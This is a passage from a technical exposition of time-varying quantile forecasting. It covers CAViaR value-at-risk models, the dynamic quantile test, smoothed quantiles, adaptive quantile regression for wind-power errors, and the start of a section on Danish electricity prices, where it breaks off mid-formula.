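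No weighting makes up for a shortage of data, though. In 400 independent days, outcomes should exceed a calibrated 0.99-quantile about four times, and the number of exceedances will be between one and seven about 93% of the time. If the forecast is too low and outcomes exceed it on 2% of days instead of 1%, the number still falls in that range about 45% of the time.

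## Tracking the risk of stock-market losses

The simplest case of a moving quantile has no outside predictors, and only the level of the quantile changes over time. Stock returns are the standard example. Their average stays close to zero, but large gains and losses cluster in turbulent periods, so tomorrow's risk depends on how turbulent the market has been lately.

Banks measure this risk with value at risk, or VaR, which is the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small probability τ over a given period. If a $10 million portfolio has a one-day VaR of 2% at τ = 0.05, it should lose more than $200,000 on one trading day in twenty. Let y_t be the return on day t in percent and V_t the VaR, written as a positive number. Then, given what the forecaster knew the day before,

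P(y_t < −V_t) = τ,

so −V_t is the τ-quantile of the return. A day on which the return falls below −V_t is a violation. Regulators have used VaR to set the capital that banks must hold, so a VaR that is too low leaves a bank exposed and one that is too high ties up its money.

Historical simulation is the rolling-window method from the previous section. Its VaR estimate drops sharply when a very bad day leaves the window, as Engle and Manganelli point out in *CAViaR* (2004).

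### Four CAViaR recursions

Engle and Manganelli instead calculate each day's VaR from the previous day's VaR and return. They call this conditional autoregressive value at risk, or CAViaR, and try four formulas:

- Symmetric absolute value: V_t = β₁ + β₂V_{t−1} + β₃|y_{t−1}|
- Asymmetric slope: V_t = β₁ + β₂V_{t−1} + β₃ max(y_{t−1}, 0) + β₄ max(−y_{t−1}, 0)
- Indirect GARCH: V_t = √(β₁ + β₂V²_{t−1} + β₃y²_{t−1})
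- Adaptive: V_t = V_{t−1} + β₁(h_{t−1} − τ)

In the adaptive formula, h is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, except that Engle and Manganelli smooth the jump slightly for returns very close to the VaR. The table shows the next day's VaR after a day with a VaR of 1.50%, calculated from their estimates for the S&P 500 at τ = 0.05.

| Recursion | Return of −4% | Return of −2% | Return of +2% |
|---|---|---|---|
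| Symmetric absolute value | 1.99 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Asymmetric slope | 2.54 | 1.97 | 1.47 |
| Indirect GARCH | 2.09 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Adaptive | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.48 |

The symmetric and indirect GARCH formulas respond to the size of the return but not to its sign. The asymmetric slope formula responds to both, and here its coefficient on losses is more than seven times its coefficient on gains. The adaptive formula responds only to whether there was a violation. One violation raises the VaR by as much as 19 days without a violation lower it, so the violation rate must approach 5% in the long run unless the VaR drifts without limit. The method for COVID-19 death forecasts in a later section relies on the same balance.

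In all four formulas the quantile changes every day, but the coefficients, written β(τ) in the first section, depend on the quantile level and not on the date. The VaR changes only because yesterday's VaR and return change, so CAViaR can track a turbulent market but not a change in how the market responds to turbulence.

The coefficients minimize the pinball loss, as in ordinary quantile regression. But yesterday's VaR also depends on the coefficients, so the problem is no longer a linear program and may have several local minima. Engle and Manganelli therefore drew at least 10,000 random sets of starting values for each model, kept the best 5 to 15 and improved each numerically.

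### The dynamic quantile test

A good VaR forecast should have the right share of violations, and nobody should be able to predict them. To test both properties, Engle and Manganelli define

Hit_t = 1{y_t < −V_t} − τ,

which is 1 − τ on a violation and −τ on any other day. If the forecast is correct, the expected value of Hit_t is zero given anything known the day before. The dynamic quantile test therefore regresses the hits on such information. With the hits in a vector and the q regressors in a matrix X, the out-of-sample statistic is

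DQ = Hit′X(X′X)⁻¹X′Hit / (τ(1 − τ)),

which in large samples has a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom if the forecasts are correct. Engle and Manganelli use a constant, the VaR forecast and the last four hits. The constant checks the violation rate, and the past hits check for clustering. The forecast itself exposes cases like the forecaster in the previous section who issued plus or minus infinity at random, whose violations have the right frequency and no clustering.

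Suppose a 5% VaR has 25 violations in 500 days, which is the expected 5%, but five of them come the day after another violation. If violations were independent, we would expect only one or two such pairs. The test statistic with the previous day's hit as the only regressor is 12.5, above the 1% critical value of 6.6.

The out-of-sample test requires only the forecasts and the returns, so a regulator can apply it without knowing a bank's model. The in-sample version needs a correction because the coefficients are estimated from the same returns that the test uses.

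### General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500

Engle and Manganelli applied the four recursions to 3,392 daily prices from April 1986 to April 1999. They estimated the coefficients on the first 2,892 observations and tested the forecasts on the last 500. The table gives the share of violations in the test period, with the p-value of the dynamic quantile test in brackets.

| Recursion | GM, 5% | IBM, 5% | S&P 500, 5% | GM, 1% | IBM, 1% | S&P 500, 1% |
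|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric absolute value | 4.8% (0.99) | 6.0% (0.09) | 5.6% (0.0005) | 1.4% (0.90) | 1.6% (0.03) | 1.8% (0.02) |
| Asymmetric slope | 5.0% (0.92) | 7.4% (0.007) | 6.4% (0.0007) | 1.4% (0.94) | 1.6% (0.04) | 1.6% (0.05) |
| Indirect GARCH | 4.6% (0.88) | 7.4% (0.12) | 5.8% (0.0001) | 1.2% (0.93) | 1.6% (0.04) | 1.8% (0.03) |
| Adaptive | 6.0% (0.37) | 5.0% (0.50) | 4.6% (0.02) | 1.8% (0.002) | 1.6% (0.0009) | 1.2% (0.004) |

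All four recursions did well for General Motors at the 5% level. For the S&P 500, the symmetric formula had a violation rate of 5.6%, well within sampling error of 5%, but the test decisively rejected it because the violations were predictable. Engle and Manganelli attribute the failures on this index to a burst of volatility that roughly coincided with the test period. At the 1% level, the adaptive formula failed for all three series, even the S&P 500, where its violation rate was 1.2%.

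The asymmetric slope formula had the lowest in-sample pinball loss in every case, but 7.4% of IBM's test returns violated the formula's 5% VaR. Engle and Manganelli regard this as overfitting. In-sample violation rates would not have revealed the problem, because choosing coefficients that minimize the pinball loss keeps these rates close to the target. At the 5% level, they were between 4.7% and 5.1% for all models.

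The evidence at the 1% level is thin. The test period contains only six to nine violations for each model, so the chi-squared approximation is rough.

### Volatility models

The main alternative to modelling a quantile directly is to forecast volatility and derive every quantile from it. The usual model is GARCH, short for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity. In its simplest form,

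y_t = σ_t e_t, with σ²_t = ω + αy²_{t−1} + βσ²_{t−1},

where the e_t are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A large return in either direction raises tomorrow's variance, and the last term makes the effect fade gradually. Without that term the model would need many past returns to describe shocks that last, as *Conditional Quantile Estimation for GARCH Models* notes.

The τ-quantile of the return is σ_t times the τ-quantile of e, so all quantiles move in proportion. If e is normal, the 1% VaR is 1.41 times the 5% VaR every day. Assuming this proportionality is efficient if it is true, because every return then helps to estimate the risk in the tails, but more data will not correct the error if it is false.

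Engle and Manganelli's estimates offer a rough check. Under GARCH, V_t = cσ_t for some constant c that depends on τ. Multiplying the variance equation by c² gives

V²_t = c²ω + c²αy²_{t−1} + βV²_{t−1},

which is the indirect GARCH recursion. Its coefficient on V²_{t−1} is β, whatever the quantile level. For the S&P 500, however, the estimate is 0.929 at the 5% level and 0.835 at the 1% level, a difference of about four standard errors if the two estimates are independent. For General Motors the difference is about two standard errors, and for IBM it is negligible. Engle and Manganelli also conclude that the extreme tail may follow a different process from the rest of the distribution, because their test favours different models at the two levels. The case is suggestive rather than strong, since only about 29 in-sample returns fall below each 1% quantile.

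### The quantile as a hidden level

CAViaR leaves the forecaster to choose a formula, and De Rossi and Harvey object that there is no theory to guide the choice. They start from a model of how the quantile itself moves:

y_t = ξ_t + ε_t, with ξ_t = ξ_{t−1} + η_t.

Here ξ_t is the τ-quantile, the error ε_t is negative with probability τ, and η_t is a normally distributed step with mean zero. The quantile follows an unobserved random walk, so the forecaster has to infer its path from the returns.

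To obtain a criterion for the best path, De Rossi and Harvey give ε_t a density proportional to exp(−ρ_τ(ε_t)/ω), where ω is a scale parameter. This is only a device, since the assumption cannot hold at two quantile levels at once. The most likely path then minimizes

Σ ρ_τ(y_t − ξ_t) + (1/2q) Σ (ξ_t − ξ_{t−1})²,

where q is the variance of the steps divided by ω. The first sum is the pinball loss and the second penalizes movement, so a larger q lets the quantile move more freely. The settings for General Motors in the first section, such as 0.09 for the 5% quantile, are square roots of q.

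Let I_t equal τ if the return is above the quantile and τ − 1 if it is below. Setting the derivative with respect to ξ_t to zero gives

ξ_t = ½(ξ_{t−1} + ξ_{t+1}) + (q/2)I_t

for every date except the first and last. Each quantile is the midpoint of its neighbours plus a small adjustment, upwards if the return was above it and downwards if the return was below. How far above or below makes no difference.

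These equations are awkward to solve directly because I_t depends on the unknown quantile. De Rossi and Harvey solve them by repeating a standard calculation:

1. Start with the ordinary sample quantile at every date.
2. Create an artificial observation for each date by adding I_t to the current estimate of ξ_t.
3. Apply the Kalman filter and smoother to the artificial observations. This method estimates a hidden level from noisy data by passing through the series forwards and then backwards.
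4. Use the result as the new estimate and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

The smoother finds the path on which each point equals the average of its two neighbours plus q/2 times the gap between the artificial observation and the path. Once the estimates stop changing, that gap is I_t and the equations hold. Sometimes the best path runs exactly through a return, where I_t has no definite value. On those dates, the algorithm uses the actual return and sets the observation's noise to zero, which forces the path through it. A slower algorithm then refines the result one date at a time.

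### Why the right share lies on each side

The equations also imply that a smoothed quantile always has about the right number of past returns below it. Summing the equations over all dates, including the first and last, cancels the penalty terms, because every step ξ_t − ξ_{t−1} appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The I_t must therefore sum to zero.

Suppose first that the path runs through none of the T returns and that n of them lie below it. Then

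n(τ − 1) + (T − n)τ = 0,

which gives n = τT.

If the path runs through k returns, each of those dates can contribute anything from τ − 1 to τ, so together they contribute at most kτ. The contributions from the other dates must offset this total, so their sum, τT − n − kτ, is at least −kτ. The number of returns below the path, n, is therefore at most τT. Applying the same argument to the lower limit, τ − 1, shows that at most (1 − τ)T returns lie above the path. For the 5% quantile of the 2,000 General Motors returns, at most 100 lie below the path and at most 1,900 above it.

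The result holds for every q, so it does not help us choose one. De Rossi and Harvey choose q by cross-validation, leaving out one observation at a time and scoring the quantile at that date with the pinball loss. In simulations with 500 observations, cross-validation worked less well towards the tails. In one setting, the best value of √q was about 1.30 for all three quantiles, but the typical choice was 1.20 for the median, 1.00 for the 25% quantile and 0.80 for the 10% quantile. The method therefore tends to make tail quantiles change too slowly, which is another reason to distrust the nearly flat 1% quantile for General Motors.

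Choosing q separately for each level can also make a quantile change too abruptly. De Rossi and Harvey fitted quantiles to 288 months of US inflation, from July 1981 to June 2005. Cross-validation set √q to 0.008 for the 25% quantile, twice the value for the median, and the 25% quantile moved abruptly. With the median's value, it moved much more like the other quantiles. They suggest making q a simple function of τ as a compromise.

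### Testing for a constant quantile

Before fitting a moving quantile, it is worth checking whether the quantile moves at all. De Rossi and Harvey calculate the ordinary sample quantile, define I_t relative to it, and add up the I_t from the start of the sample to each date. If the quantile is constant, the returns below it are scattered evenly and the running total stays near zero. If they cluster in one part of the sample, it strays far from zero. The test statistic is

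(1/(T²τ(1 − τ))) Σ_t (I_1 + … + I_t)²,

with critical values of 0.461 at the 5% significance level and 0.743 at the 1% level.

| Quantile of General Motors returns | 1% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test statistic | 0.289 | 1.823 | 1.026 | 2.526 | 1.544 | 2.962 | 0.354 |

The test rejects constancy for every quantile except the two most extreme ones. It measures the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. Its value is high for the median, even though the fitted median hardly moved, because returns are dense there and even a small shift is detectable.

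Similar tests on pairs of quantiles give a statistic of 3.210 for a change in the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles, but only 0.039 for a change in asymmetry. The two tails apparently moved outwards and inwards together, as a GARCH model with symmetric errors would imply.

These critical values assume independent returns. In a GARCH process, violations cluster even when the long-run distribution never changes, and this clustering alone can make the basic test reject constancy. *Tests of time-invariance* (Busetti and Harvey, 2007) corrects for this by replacing τ(1 − τ) with a variance estimate that allows for correlation over time. The correction lowers the statistics for the five middle quantiles, but the test still rejects constancy for all five at the 5% level.

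### How much a large loss should count

If the quantile follows a random walk, tomorrow's forecast is the latest filtered quantile. De Rossi and Harvey show that a simple recursion, which moves the quantile up or down each day in proportion to I_t, approximates this forecast. The recursion is the adaptive CAViaR formula without the smoothing.

They consider it an advantage that the adaptive formula ignores the size of a return, because one freak return cannot distort the forecast. With Engle and Manganelli's 5% estimates for General Motors, a one-day loss of 20% raises a VaR of 2.5% to 7.4% under the indirect GARCH formula but only to 2.8% under the adaptive one. The adaptive forecast is better if the loss is an isolated accident, but it will be too low for weeks if the loss marks the start of a crisis. The adaptive formula's failures at the 1% level suggest that the size of a loss contains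 useful information about the extreme tail.

Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, take a middle course. Expected shortfall is the average return on the days when the return falls below the VaR threshold, and the Basel III banking rules emphasize it because VaR gives no indication of how bad those days are. No loss function is lowest at the true expected shortfall alone, but some are lowest at the true VaR and expected shortfall together. With v for the quantile and e for the expected shortfall, both negative, Patton and colleagues use

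L = −(1/(τe))·1{y ≤ v}(v − y) + v/e + log(−e) − 1.

Their models are score-driven, so after each return the forecast moves in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that return. The adaptive formula does this for the pinball loss, and a later section on electricity demand extends the idea to coefficients on predictors. Under the loss L, a return above v has the same effect whatever its size, while the effect of a return below v grows in proportion to the stock-market loss. A large loss below v therefore moves the forecast more than a small one, but a large gain doesn't raise the VaR as it would under GARCH.

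In the two-factor version, v and e move separately. The one-factor version makes them fixed multiples of one moving quantity, so their ratio is constant, as under GARCH, but the model does not require an assumed distribution for the returns. On four international stock indices from 1990 to 2016, Patton and colleagues found that their models forecast better than GARCH models and rolling windows.

### Recent comparisons

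Later results are less favourable to score-driven models. *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns* (2026) ranks more than twenty models on eight series, using only 250 days of data for each estimate. For the 5% VaR, a new model that derives the scale of returns from quantiles came first, GARCH with Student t errors seventh, GARCH with normal errors eleventh and a score-driven model twenty-first. The short window may partly explain the score-driven model's low rank, since it contains only 12 or 13 returns below the 5% quantile, which provide little information for a model that responds mainly to violations. For 1% VaR and expected shortfall together, GARCH with normal errors fell to twenty-fifth place, as one would expect if its volatility forecasts are adequate but the normal distribution's tails are too thin.

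The standard CAViaR models have performed reasonably well. In data from March 2008 to November 2025, *Modeling and Forecasting Tail Risk Spillovers* (2026) finds that their violation rates are close to 5% and that the dynamic quantile test does not reject them.

In the largest of these comparisons, *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, Taylor and Wang (2025) used 90 methods to forecast 2.5% VaR and expected shortfall for six stock indices. Of these methods, 54 were GARCH models and 18 were CAViaR models. Some methods used the day's price range or five-minute returns instead of the daily return. Combining all 90 worked well, but combining six dissimilar methods, weighted by past performance, was the most accurate overall. The benefit of adding other families of models suggests that no single family contains all the useful information.

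Taylor and Wang also re-estimated every method's parameters each day, using the latest 1,800 days of data, so even the coefficients of a CAViaR model change over time. They change slowly because each new day replaces only one of the 1,800.

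## Refitting wind-power quantiles on recent data

Wind-power forecasters also refit their models by replacing old observations with new ones, but their quantiles depend on a predictor, the forecast of a wind farm's output. Grid operators and traders receive such a forecast, usually calculated from a weather forecast, for every hour and need to know how far the actual output may differ from it. *Improved Wind Power Prediction* (Madsen, Møller and colleagues, 2007) cites a study of the Dutch market in which an advanced forecasting tool cut trading costs by 38% and a reliable estimate of the uncertainty saved a further 39%.

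### Why the errors depend on the predicted power

A wind turbine produces nothing in a very light wind. As the wind strengthens, output rises steeply, roughly with the cube of the wind speed, until the turbine reaches its rated power, the most it can produce. In this steep range, a small error in the wind forecast causes a large error in the power forecast. If the forecast is 8 metres per second and the wind blows at 9, output is about 42% higher than predicted. If the forecast is 15 and the wind blows at 16, most turbines run at rated power either way, so the power error is close to zero.

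The errors are therefore largest when the predicted power is moderate. They are skewed near the limits, because a farm with a forecast close to zero can produce much more than predicted but hardly any less. Madsen and colleagues found that predicted power was the most important variable for predicting the uncertainty.

This relation changes over time as turbines go out of service, the seasons bring different weather, and meteorologists revise their models. At Klim, the Danish wind farm, the power forecast was a weighted combination of three forecasts based on different weather models, and the weights changed during the year. Quantiles fitted to last spring's forecast errors may therefore describe a forecasting system no longer in use.

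### Bending a linear regression

Let p be the predicted power and y the error, meaning actual minus predicted output. The quartiles of y should be close together at both ends of the range of p and far apart in the middle, which straight lines can't achieve. The solution is to replace p with several functions of p:

Q_τ(y|p) = α(τ) + β₁(τ)b₁(p) + … + β_m(τ)b_m(p).

This is a curve in p, but it is still linear in the coefficients, so ordinary quantile regression can fit it.

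For example, a model for a 21-megawatt farm might use the functions p, max(p − 7, 0) and max(p − 14, 0). With an intercept of 0.1 and coefficients of 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, the upper quartile of the error rises from 0.1 megawatts at p = 0 to 1.5 at p = 7, stays there until p = 14 and falls back to 0.1 at p = 21. The slope changes at 7 and 14, which are called knots.

Splines are a smoother version, usually made of cubic curves that join at the knots without a corner. Møller and colleagues place the knots at quantiles of the predicted power, so each stretch between knots contains a similar number of observations. When they use several predictors, they add up one curve for each and set every curve to zero at its left end. Otherwise, adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another would leave the forecast unchanged, and the coefficients would not be unique.

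### The linear program

Suppose there are N observations and K coefficients. Write each residual as r_i⁺ − r_i⁻, where r_i⁺ is the distance of the outcome above the fitted quantile and r_i⁻ its distance below. The linear program is then to minimise

τ Σ r_i⁺ + (1 − τ) Σ r_i⁻

subject to x_i′β + r_i⁺ − r_i⁻ = y_i for every i, with no r_i⁺ or r_i⁻ negative.

The loss is made up of flat faces that meet at edges and corners, so its minimum lies at a corner (sometimes at several). At a corner, the fitted surface passes exactly through K of the observations. If h is the set of these K observations, the coefficients are

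β = X(h)⁻¹y(h),

where X(h) contains their predictors and y(h) their outcomes. Finding the best coefficients therefore amounts to finding the best set of K observations.

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner. At each step it lowers the loss by exchanging one observation in h for another. To check whether any such exchange remains, we give every observation above the surface the weight τ and every observation below it the weight τ − 1. We then calculate the weights for the K observations on the surface that make the weighted sum of all the predictor vectors zero. The solution is optimal if these K weights all lie between τ − 1 and τ. Otherwise, moving the surface off an observation whose weight is outside this range will lower the loss.

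### One observation in, one out

Møller, Nielsen and Madsen (2008), in *Time-adaptive quantile regression*, start the simplex method from the previous solution instead of solving this program from scratch every hour. The previous solution is usually almost right because nearly all the data are the same.

For example, a forecaster could fit the 0.75-quantile of the error as a linear function of the predicted power, using the latest five observations.

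| | Predicted power | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 4 | 0 |
| | 2 | 1 |
| | 6 | −1 |
| | 8 | 1 |
| Newest | 10 | 3 |

The best line is 0.5 + 0.25p, which passes through the observations at p = 2 and p = 10. The other three observations lie below the line and have weights of −0.25 each. The two on the line have weights of 0.375 each, well within the permitted range of −0.25 to 0.75.

In the next hour, the predicted power is 9 and the error is 4. This observation replaces the oldest one and lies 1.25 above the line. The weights on the line are now 0.09 at p = 2 and −0.34 at p = 10. The second weight is too low, so the line must rise above the observation at p = 10. It pivots around the observation at p = 2 until it passes through the new one, which gives 0.14 + 0.43p. The weights become 0.11 and 0.64, both within the range, so the algorithm stops after one exchange. The total pinball loss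 has fallen from 2.06 to 1.93.

If the observation being dropped lies on the line, another must replace it before the search can continue. Jørgensen, Møller and colleagues (2025) report in *Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts* that the algorithm often needs no more than two iterations, even with 5,000 observations and 20 predictors.

The forecasts may not need hourly updates. Hansen (2007), in *Efficient Numerical Methods for Adaptive Quantile Regression*, rewrote the program to run faster and then found that frequent updates improve the quantiles, but weekly updates are enough. For a single farm, a complete weekly refit would then be a simple alternative. The fast update matters more to a forecaster with many farms, quantile levels and horizons.

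### Keeping the windy hours

A short rolling window can lose all the data for some conditions. After two calm weeks, a two-week window contains no windy hours, so there is no data to determine the curve at high predicted power. Jørgensen and colleagues tried a 192-hour window, and when the wind picked up after a calm spell, some predictions were 10 or even 100 times the actual output. They settled on 5,000 hours, or about seven months.

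Møller and colleagues divide the range of predicted power into bins at the spline knots and keep up to 300 observations in each bin. Once a bin is full, each new observation replaces the oldest one in it. During a calm month, new observations quickly replace those in the low-power bins, while the high-power bins keep observations from the most recent windy hours, however old they are.

How far back the data go therefore depends on the conditions. A bin that receives half of all hours covers the last 25 days, while one that receives an hour in fifty covers about 20 months. This is sensible, since the forecaster relies on older data only where observations are rare. But if the errors in strong winds change, the bin for those rare conditions will contain outdated observations for a long time. Unusual values of any predictor not used to define the bins can also still disappear from the data.

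Another approach is to store what was learned in each type of weather and reuse it when that weather returns. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Agent-in-the-Loop Residual Adaptation for Evolving Wind Power Regimes*, leave the forecasting model fixed and train separate corrections for regimes such as cold waves and destructive storms. A software agent identifies the regime and applies a correction only when recent errors support it. Across nine forecasting models, the corrections lowered the mean absolute error by 11% to 20% on average. However, they apply to single-value forecasts, and how much they would improve quantile forecasts remains an open question.

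### The Klim wind farm

Møller and colleagues tested adaptive quantiles on 7,272 hourly observations from Klim, from February to the start of December 2003, with forecasts 1 to 24 hours ahead. They fitted the fixed models to the 3,648 observations up to early July and tested them on the rest. The adaptive models used the bins and kept updating during the test period.

The table compares both versions for three sets of predictors. The loss is the sum of the average pinball losses at the two quartiles, and the width is the average distance between the quartiles. Both are in kilowatts. Crossings are the test hours when the upper quartile was below the lower one.

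| Predictors | Version | Below lower quartile | Below upper quartile | Loss | Width | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | Fixed | 21.6% | 73.6% | 1,012 | 2,333 | 71 |
| | Adaptive | 22.0% | 73.4% | 1,001 | 2,158 | 33 |
| Combined forecast and its differences from the three inputs | Fixed | 29.2% | 78.3% | 995 | 2,366 | 13 |
| | Adaptive | 27.3% | 75.4% | 985 | 2,095 | 1 |
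| Combined forecast and the three inputs, all as splines | Fixed | 25.0% | 76.9% | 999 | 2,361 | 38 |
| | Adaptive | 25.6% | 73.8% | 1,007 | 2,083 | 75 |

With the combined forecast alone, adaptation made the intervals 7.5% narrower and hardly changed their overall coverage, but the loss fell by only 1%. Coverage at particular levels of predicted power improved more, with its typical deviation from the intended coverage falling from 0.069 to 0.037. The fixed model's errors at different power levels had partly cancelled out in the overall figures.

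Nearly all of the reduction in loss came from the upper quartile, where the loss fell from 557 to 546. The lower quartile's loss was about 455 in both versions. Møller and colleagues report twelve models under the same number in both versions. Adaptation lowered the upper quartile's loss in all twelve, raised the lower quartile's loss in eleven, and lowered the combined loss in eight. They conclude that the upper quartile should be adaptive and the lower one fixed. Adaptation probably didn't help the lower quartile because that quartile changed little over the year, so refitting it on fewer observations mainly added noise.

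The model with splines for all four forecasts has 21 coefficients, compared with six for the simplest model. Adaptation increased its loss, and its largest quantile crossing grew from 14 to 479 kilowatts. The four forecasts are closely related, so their curves can offset one another, and limited data don't determine each curve well. Forecasters can prevent crossing by adding constraints to the linear program, as *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) does for wind speed, but then they have to fit the quantile levels jointly.

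The study's limitations weaken its evidence for adaptation. The fixed models' training data included no autumn, so a full year of data might have removed some of their disadvantage. The study covers one farm and gives no standard errors, and because hourly errors are correlated, a 1% difference in the loss could be due to chance. *Time-adaptive quantile regression*, which also uses wind-power data, reports better results for the adaptive model on every measure considered, but at Klim the outcome depended on the quantile and the predictors.

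### Adding a neural network

Jørgensen and colleagues use the same algorithm with different predictors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its weather model 51 times, mostly from slightly altered starting conditions, and a commercial provider converts each run into a forecast of Danish wind power. These 51 forecasts, called an ensemble, tend to lie too close together, so actual output falls outside their range too often.

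The method, called NABQR, has two stages. A neural network first turns the 51 forecasts into 20 corrected series, also using ensemble values from up to 48 hours earlier. It is a long short-term memory network, a type designed for sequences, and is trained to minimise the pinball loss at all levels together. Time-adaptive quantile regression then uses the 20 series as predictors, in place of the spline terms used at Klim, and produces 13 quantiles between the 0.05 and 0.95 levels. The network was trained once, on data up to August 2023, and only the regression coefficients changed during the test.

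The test covered March to October 2024, with forecasts 12 to 36 hours ahead. The table shows the mean absolute error of the median forecast, divided by that of the original ensemble. Gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, is the main method compared.

| Wind power | Network only | Adaptive regression only | Both (NABQR) | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
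| West, offshore | 0.976 | 0.939 | 0.961 | 1.110 |
| West, onshore | 0.995 | 1.028 | 0.911 | 0.987 |
| East, offshore | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.930 | 0.933 |
| East, onshore | 0.976 | 0.605 | 0.602 | 0.602 |

Jørgensen and colleagues report improvements of up to 40%. The largest was for onshore wind in eastern Denmark, while those in the other three series were between 4% and 9%. In the eastern onshore series, the adaptive regression alone reduced the error by 39.5% and the network alone by 2.4%. Adding the network to the regression gained only another 0.3 percentage points.

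Elsewhere, the contributions of the network and the regression are harder to separate. For onshore wind in the west, the network alone hardly helped and the regression alone made the forecast worse, but together they reduced the error by 8.9%. The network's outputs apparently suited the regression better as predictors than the raw ensemble did. For offshore wind in the west, the regression did better without the network.

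Even the 39.5% can't be credited to time-varying coefficients, because gradient boosting achieved the same error in that series, apparently after a single fit to the training data. The original forecasts for eastern onshore wind probably had a large systematic error that any method fitted to local output could remove. Isolating the benefit of adaptation would require comparing the adaptive regression with a fixed quantile regression on the same predictors. Jørgensen and colleagues ran a standard quantile regression but report only that gradient boosting beat it on all measures.

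Averaged over all the quantiles, NABQR had a lower pinball loss than gradient boosting in both western series and a higher one in both eastern series.

The scores also exclude hours in which wind farms were likely to be shut down, which Jørgensen and colleagues removed from both the training and the test data. Danish wind farms sometimes shut down because the grid is congested or the electricity price is negative, and the ensemble does not predict these shutdowns. A forecaster in daily operation would face larger errors unless another model predicted them.

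### Updating a distribution instead

Instead of estimating separate coefficients for every level, Shen and colleagues update the parameters of a single distribution, from which all quantiles follow. They first rescale output to a fraction x of the farm's maximum and transform it to

z = ln(x^ν / (1 − x^ν)),

where the shape parameter ν controls the skewness. The transformed output can take any value, so they forecast it with a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of up to six recent values. Any probability beyond the limits of zero and full output is assigned to the limits themselves.

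If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z, and z_τ is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, the τ-quantile of x between the limits is

(e^(μ + σz_τ) / (1 + e^(μ + σz_τ)))^(1/ν).

With ν = 1 and σ = 0.5, the 80% interval runs from 0.35 to 0.65 of capacity when the median is 0.5. When the median is 0.9, it runs from 0.83 to 0.94, extending further below the median than above it. The transformation makes the uncertainty depend on the predicted power in roughly the right way, whereas quantile regression has to estimate this dependence from data through the spline terms. It also prevents the quantiles from crossing. As with GARCH models of stock returns, every observation helps to estimate all the quantiles, but updating doesn't help if the quantiles change in ways that μ, σ and ν can't reproduce.

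Shen and colleagues tested several ways of updating the parameters on half-hourly data from British wind farms. They trained each model on one year and tested it on the next, which gave three test years for 101 farms. The table shows the average CRPS as a percentage of maximum output. The persistence forecast is centred on the latest observed output, and the fixed model keeps its parameters for the whole test year.

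| Method | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 3.793 | 4.108 | 3.815 |
| Fixed parameters | 3.671 | 3.976 | 3.664 |
| Recursive least squares | 3.676 | 3.996 | 3.667 |
| Newton–Raphson | 3.701 | 4.001 | 3.694 |
| Bayesian with varying ν | 3.651 | 3.975 | 3.644 |

Recursive least squares updates the linear coefficients and the variance but keeps ν fixed. Pierrot and Pinson's *Adaptive Generalized Logit-Normal Distributions for Wind Power Short-Term Forecasting* (2020) uses a Newton–Raphson method that adjusts all the parameters after each observation to increase the likelihood of recent data. The Bayesian method uses the previous estimates as a prior, slightly increases their uncertainty and combines them with the new data.

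Only the Bayesian method beat the fixed parameters in every year, by about 0.5% in 2021 and 2023 and by almost nothing in 2022. The other two adaptive methods did worse than the fixed parameters. The fixed model here was trained on a full year of data, covering every season, which may be why adaptation gained even less than at Klim. The forecasts also use output observed in the last few hours, so they respond to changing conditions even when the coefficients stay the same.

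Results differed widely between farms, which the averages do not show. Among the seven methods in the full comparison, Newton–Raphson had the best score in 91 of the 303 combinations of farm and year but came last or second to last in 126. Shen and colleagues attribute the bad results to numerical instability when the method updates on single observations. The Bayesian method with varying ν came first 129 times and last or second to last 40 times. The fixed model came first only 31 times but was never last.

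The methods also discount old data at different rates. Recursive least squares multiplies the weight of old data by 0.9999 at each step, giving an effective memory of about 20,000 half-hours, or nearly 14 months. The Bayesian method uses a factor of 0.995, which gives about eight days by the same formula. Part of its advantage may therefore come from the shorter memory rather than the Bayesian updating.

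None of these methods deals well with abrupt changes. Shen and colleagues excluded 27 of the original 128 farms from the main comparison because their apparent capacity varied too much, for example while new turbines were being connected. In practice, a forecaster would usually know how many turbines are available and could rescale the output instead of waiting for the parameters to adapt.

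## Building a full distribution for Danish electricity prices

Electricity prices can jump to several times their usual level or fall below zero, whereas a wind farm's output stays between zero and its capacity. Price forecasters therefore need to describe the extremes as well as the middle of the distribution. *Predictive Densities for Day-Ahead Electricity Prices Using Time-Adaptive Quantile Regression* (Jónsson, Pinson and colleagues, 2014) does this for western Denmark by combining the updating algorithm used at Klim with a separate model for each tail.

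The prices come from the day-ahead auction of Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange. By noon each day, buyers and sellers submit bids for every hour of the next day, and the price for each hour is set where the supply and demand curves cross. If the transmission lines to neighbouring regions are full, western Denmark gets its own price. Supply curves are steep at high production, where a small change in demand can move the price a lot.

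The data run from 21 December 2008 to December 2011. Jónsson and colleagues fitted their models on the data up to the end of 2009 and tested them on the following two years.

### Quantiles around a point forecast

Jónsson and colleagues start from an existing point forecast of each hour's price, issued before 11:00 on the previous day. They forecast the quantiles of the point forecast's error ε and add them to the point forecast. If the predicted price is 300 kroner per megawatt-hour and the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles of the error are −80 and 100, the 90% interval for the price runs from 220 to 400 kroner.

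Errors are easier to model than prices. The point forecast has already removed most of the daily cycle, and the average error hardly depends on demand or wind power. The spread of the errors still varies, most strongly with the predicted price p. The model for each quantile is therefore

Q_τ(ε) = β_{1,t}(τ)b₁(p) + … + β_{K,t}(τ)b_K(p) + γ_t(τ)L,

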